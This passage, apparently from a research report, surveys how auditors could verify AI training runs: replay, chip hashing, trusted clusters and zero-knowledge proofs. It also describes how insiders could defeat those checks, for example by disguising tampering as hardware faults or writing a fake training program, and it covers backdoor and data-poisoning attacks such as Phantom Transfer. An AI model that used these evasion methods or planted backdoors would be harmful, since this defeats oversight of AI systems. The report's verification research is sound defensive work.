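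This supports a common objection to replay at this scale. Critics of Cankaya's proposal say that a replay is exact only if every component is deterministic, including the training framework, mathematical libraries, communication between GPUs, compiler, custom routines and data pipeline. Trainers cannot fix their suppliers' closed software, and any update may make the training nondeterministic again without anyone noticing. Honest trainers would face these difficulties too, which would give them a reason to move their work to unmonitored hardware.

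Cankaya replies that the differences have few causes, which are easy to record. The trainer has to avoid operations whose order depends on timing, and log the GPU model, the exact weights, how the GPUs divide the work, the software versions and the batch sizes. A checker with this information can recompute the same arithmetic, even on other hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with an emulator for Qwen3 4B, but only for running the finished model. One critic accepted this for finished models but not for training, where every step depends on the one before. Open-1B shows that a complete training system can repeat a run exactly, though only with specially written software and on 48 GPUs.

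Even if the software is perfect, hardware faults occasionally make a chip compute a wrong number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate in large data centres at roughly one error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or between 700 and 7,000 errors in the example run. If they all affected the weights, at least half of the 1,000 segments would contain an error and fail an exact comparison, even though the trainer had done nothing wrong.

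The checker can repeat a failed replay to rule out a fault in their own machines. The trainer can also re-run the step, but getting the correct result this time can't prove that the original error was an accident. As Cankaya notes, a mismatch doesn't show whether a hardware fault or cheating caused it, and a trainer who expects the checker to excuse faults could disguise tampering as a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing the two as an open problem. An agreement on exact replay would therefore need to set in advance how many unexplained mismatches an honest trainer may have.

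### Evidence that the trainer did not select

Most of the checks described so far test records that the trainer produced. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed adding evidence from the chips themselves, so that governments could check that companies and other countries follow rules on large training runs. Shavit later helped to develop the memorisation test.

Shavit rejected repeating every training run because of the cost and the numerical noise, and because trainers would refuse to reveal their data and weights. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip pauses the chip at random moments and hashes the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors later examine randomly chosen chips. For every hash they find, the trainer must supply a training record that accounts for it, and the inspectors re-run parts of the training it describes.

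The number of inspections can be quite small. Shavit gives the example of a run with 1.27 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy about 4,030 H100s for a year at full speed. Suppose the owner has 100,000 of these chips and each saves a hash every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has a chance of

1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

of having saved at least one in the past 30 days. About 4% of the owner's chips are in the run, so a random inspection finds evidence of it 3.8% of the time. Sixty inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip.

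This would expose a large run that the trainer did not declare. It would be less effective against a trainer who altered a few steps of a declared run, because the weights are hashed at only a few random moments. Shavit also left open how to confirm that a training record is genuine when the trainer is willing to spend heavily on a forgery.

Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the computation available for forgery. Inspectors would estimate how much computation all the trainer's known chips had done, for instance from power meters, and compare this with the declared runs. If the two nearly match, the trainer had little capacity left to prepare a false record. These estimates are imprecise because a chip's useful output can range from below 1% to around 90% of its peak, depending on the job.

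### Letting a checker in without giving away the model

A trainer's data and weights could be worth more than it spent on the run, so a checker who copied them would be a serious threat. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" of chips that both sides accept and that has no outside connection. The trainer first gives the checker only hashes of the training record. The record itself goes into the cluster, which confirms that it matches the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments of training and reports whether they passed.

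Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree to trust the same chip. In this design, simple devices on the network cables hash the data passing in and out of a group of machines. Both sides receive the hashes, while the data stay in the trainer's building. When the checker later asks about certain hashes, the trainer feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the same building. Missing or mismatched data count as a failed check.

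The design is easier to apply to running a finished model than to training one. A model answering users exchanges mostly text with the outside world, but training sends very large volumes of gradients between machines. The monitored area would have to cover the whole training cluster, or the devices would have to sample traffic from its fastest connections. Cankaya suggests the monitoring should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He presents the system as a working draft that nobody has built.

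Secure hardware could make replay unnecessary. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a system developed by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a security chip found in most servers to record hashes of the software as the machine starts, and then issues a certificate linking the training code and data to the final weights. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and nobody outside the project had audited it.

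Such a certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat the chip's protections, and a trainer who owns the machines has that access. Aguirre and Millet write that a checker could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that the project does not detect poisoned data.

### A proof that keeps the data secret

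A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a trainer could prove that a training step used a batch from the committed dataset and followed the declared procedure, without showing the checker the batch or the weights. Earlier systems could prove the outputs of finished models or single fine-tuning steps, for models of up to 13 billion weights. They replaced the GPU's rounded arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covered a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU had done.

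Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that avoids proving the whole run:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training procedure.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results for each layer of the model. A device under the auditor's control separately hashes the traffic between machines.
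3. The checker picks a step, or one operation within it, and some random entries in the results.
4. The trainer re-runs that part and produces a proof that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation, with the GPU's own rounding.

The proof covers 4,605 random entries from each matrix. If 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 63%.

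The paper estimates that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Only part of that figure comes from measurements:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for software not yet optimised |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $14,000 | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
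| All proofs for a run of 100,000 steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Estimated for a suggested mix of checks |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the complete system. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary GPU arithmetic, and their first target is a model with only a million weights. They call this proof the riskiest part of the plan and acknowledge that failure would force a redesign. If everything goes well, they expect a working prototype within about three years.

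The total also leaves out the slowdown from splitting matrices among GPUs. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. According to the paper, some of the largest current models are mixture-of-experts models.

Proving a step would also cost much more than replaying it. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, an average step costs $1,000, so a full proof costs about 14 times as much as the step. The suggested mix therefore contains only ten full-step proofs, plus about 10,600 checks that each cover a single operation or a few layers. If the trainer used undeclared data in one step, a full proof of that step would reveal it, but the chance that one of the ten proofs covers that step is 1 in 10,000. The smaller checks would help only if they happened to test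 the batch. This kind of proof solves the secrecy problem but, like other spot checks, is likely to miss rare tampering.

### Training code written to fool a replay

A trainer could also cheat through the declared code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that ignores the gradient and overwrites the weights with prepared values hidden in the data. Re-running the program would produce the same weights, and a zero-knowledge proof would also pass.

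As a defence, they suggest requiring the code to have the recognisable structure of training:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

where u is the update rule. The trainer would submit separate pieces of code for the forward pass and loss, the gradient, and the update rule. The checker would run each piece in isolation and connect them with their own software, so that the update rule receives the gradients but never sees the data. They would also compute the gradient with a different program to confirm that it is correct, and might limit the update rule to 10,000 characters, which is far too short to contain a model.

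This leaves the forward pass and the loss as the main places where a dishonest trainer could hide manipulation. For instance, the loss function could reward the model for moving closer to a hidden set of weights. Baker and colleagues suggest having an AI model inspect this code and comparing the results with the usual patterns of honest training.

Real training code often merges these pieces to run faster, so the trainer might have to submit a second version that keeps them separate. The checker would then confirm that the two versions give sufficiently similar results. But this comparison again requires a tolerance, which would allow some of the tampering that exact replay rules out.

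### Who runs the second check

A second run adds little if the person who altered the first one also controls the second. In *AI Integrity*, a report on backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider several people who might tamper with training. A training engineer has direct access to the data and weights. A senior executive often has the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on repeatable training runs that outsiders can audit, and warn that recording every step would create major storage problems.

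A replay team inside the company could catch a rogue engineer if the engineer can't alter the team's records. If the same administrators control the checkpoints and the published hashes, they can replace both and leave a consistent false history. The company therefore has to send the hashes outside during training, before anyone knows which steps the checker will sample. Cankaya's design sends the hashes to both sides as the network devices produce them. The checkpoints are bulky and can stay with the trainer.

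An internal team offers much weaker protection against the company's leaders, who can decide what the team examines and whether anyone hears about a failure. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that no one person be able to approve a model for release, and that someone independent confirm that the released model matches the authorised checkpoint. This check has to continue after release if the public can use the model only through a website or app. Outsiders never receive the weights, so the company could pass a replay with one model and serve another. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved model.

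Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees and national intelligence work. These methods need little new technology and could reveal tampering that no replay sampled. How well they work depends on how many people know about the tampering and how loyal those people are, so the methods would be weakest against one person acting alone.

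The two teams also need separate software, since an altered shared library would mislead both. Cankaya proposes at least three small checking clusters, one trusted by the trainer, one by the checker and one by a third party. The clusters would use hardware and software from separate suppliers, with little shared code, and a result would leave the building only if all three agreed. They could still produce identical numbers, because each would use its own code to follow the logged order of arithmetic. For training, that would require independent versions of something like the emulator, which so far exists only for running a finished model.

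Each cluster also has to use fast, complicated chips that its owner may not fully trust. Cankaya would give those chips the inputs to a calculation but withhold the result that the trainer recorded. A much simpler machine that the owner trusts would then compare the chips' result with the recorded one. A compromised chip could still give a wrong answer, but it couldn't copy the recorded result to pass the check.

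### Who reads the declared data

Someone still has to decide whether the declared data are harmless. Baker and colleagues suggest several methods. The checker could test whether words and symbols appear at normal frequencies, trace random samples back to a public dataset or an outside supplier, see how well an existing model predicts the text, or ask an AI model to look for anything suspicious. If other AI models wrote the data, the trainer could hand over the program that generated them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the original source may be compromised.

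Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate such a review would have to be. They start from Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, which at 1,150 tokens each come to about 287,000 tokens. They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, an attacker can compensate by inserting a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the dataset. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

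False alarms make the task harder. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean text, reviewers would have 100 billion tokens to examine. A trainer preparing a dataset might accept discarding all of it, but a checker working after the run can't discard anything and has to decide whether the flagged text was harmful.

Some poisoned training data may look harmless even to a reviewer who knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. In another attack, called an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either kind of attack.

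Baker and colleagues think it is easier to search for the cause of a bad behaviour once the behaviour is known. Investigators need the exact data that produced the model, and replays that match the original training could show that they have it. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data and code securely so that checkers can examine them again when better methods exist. This might also deter a trainer whose tampering would pass today's review.
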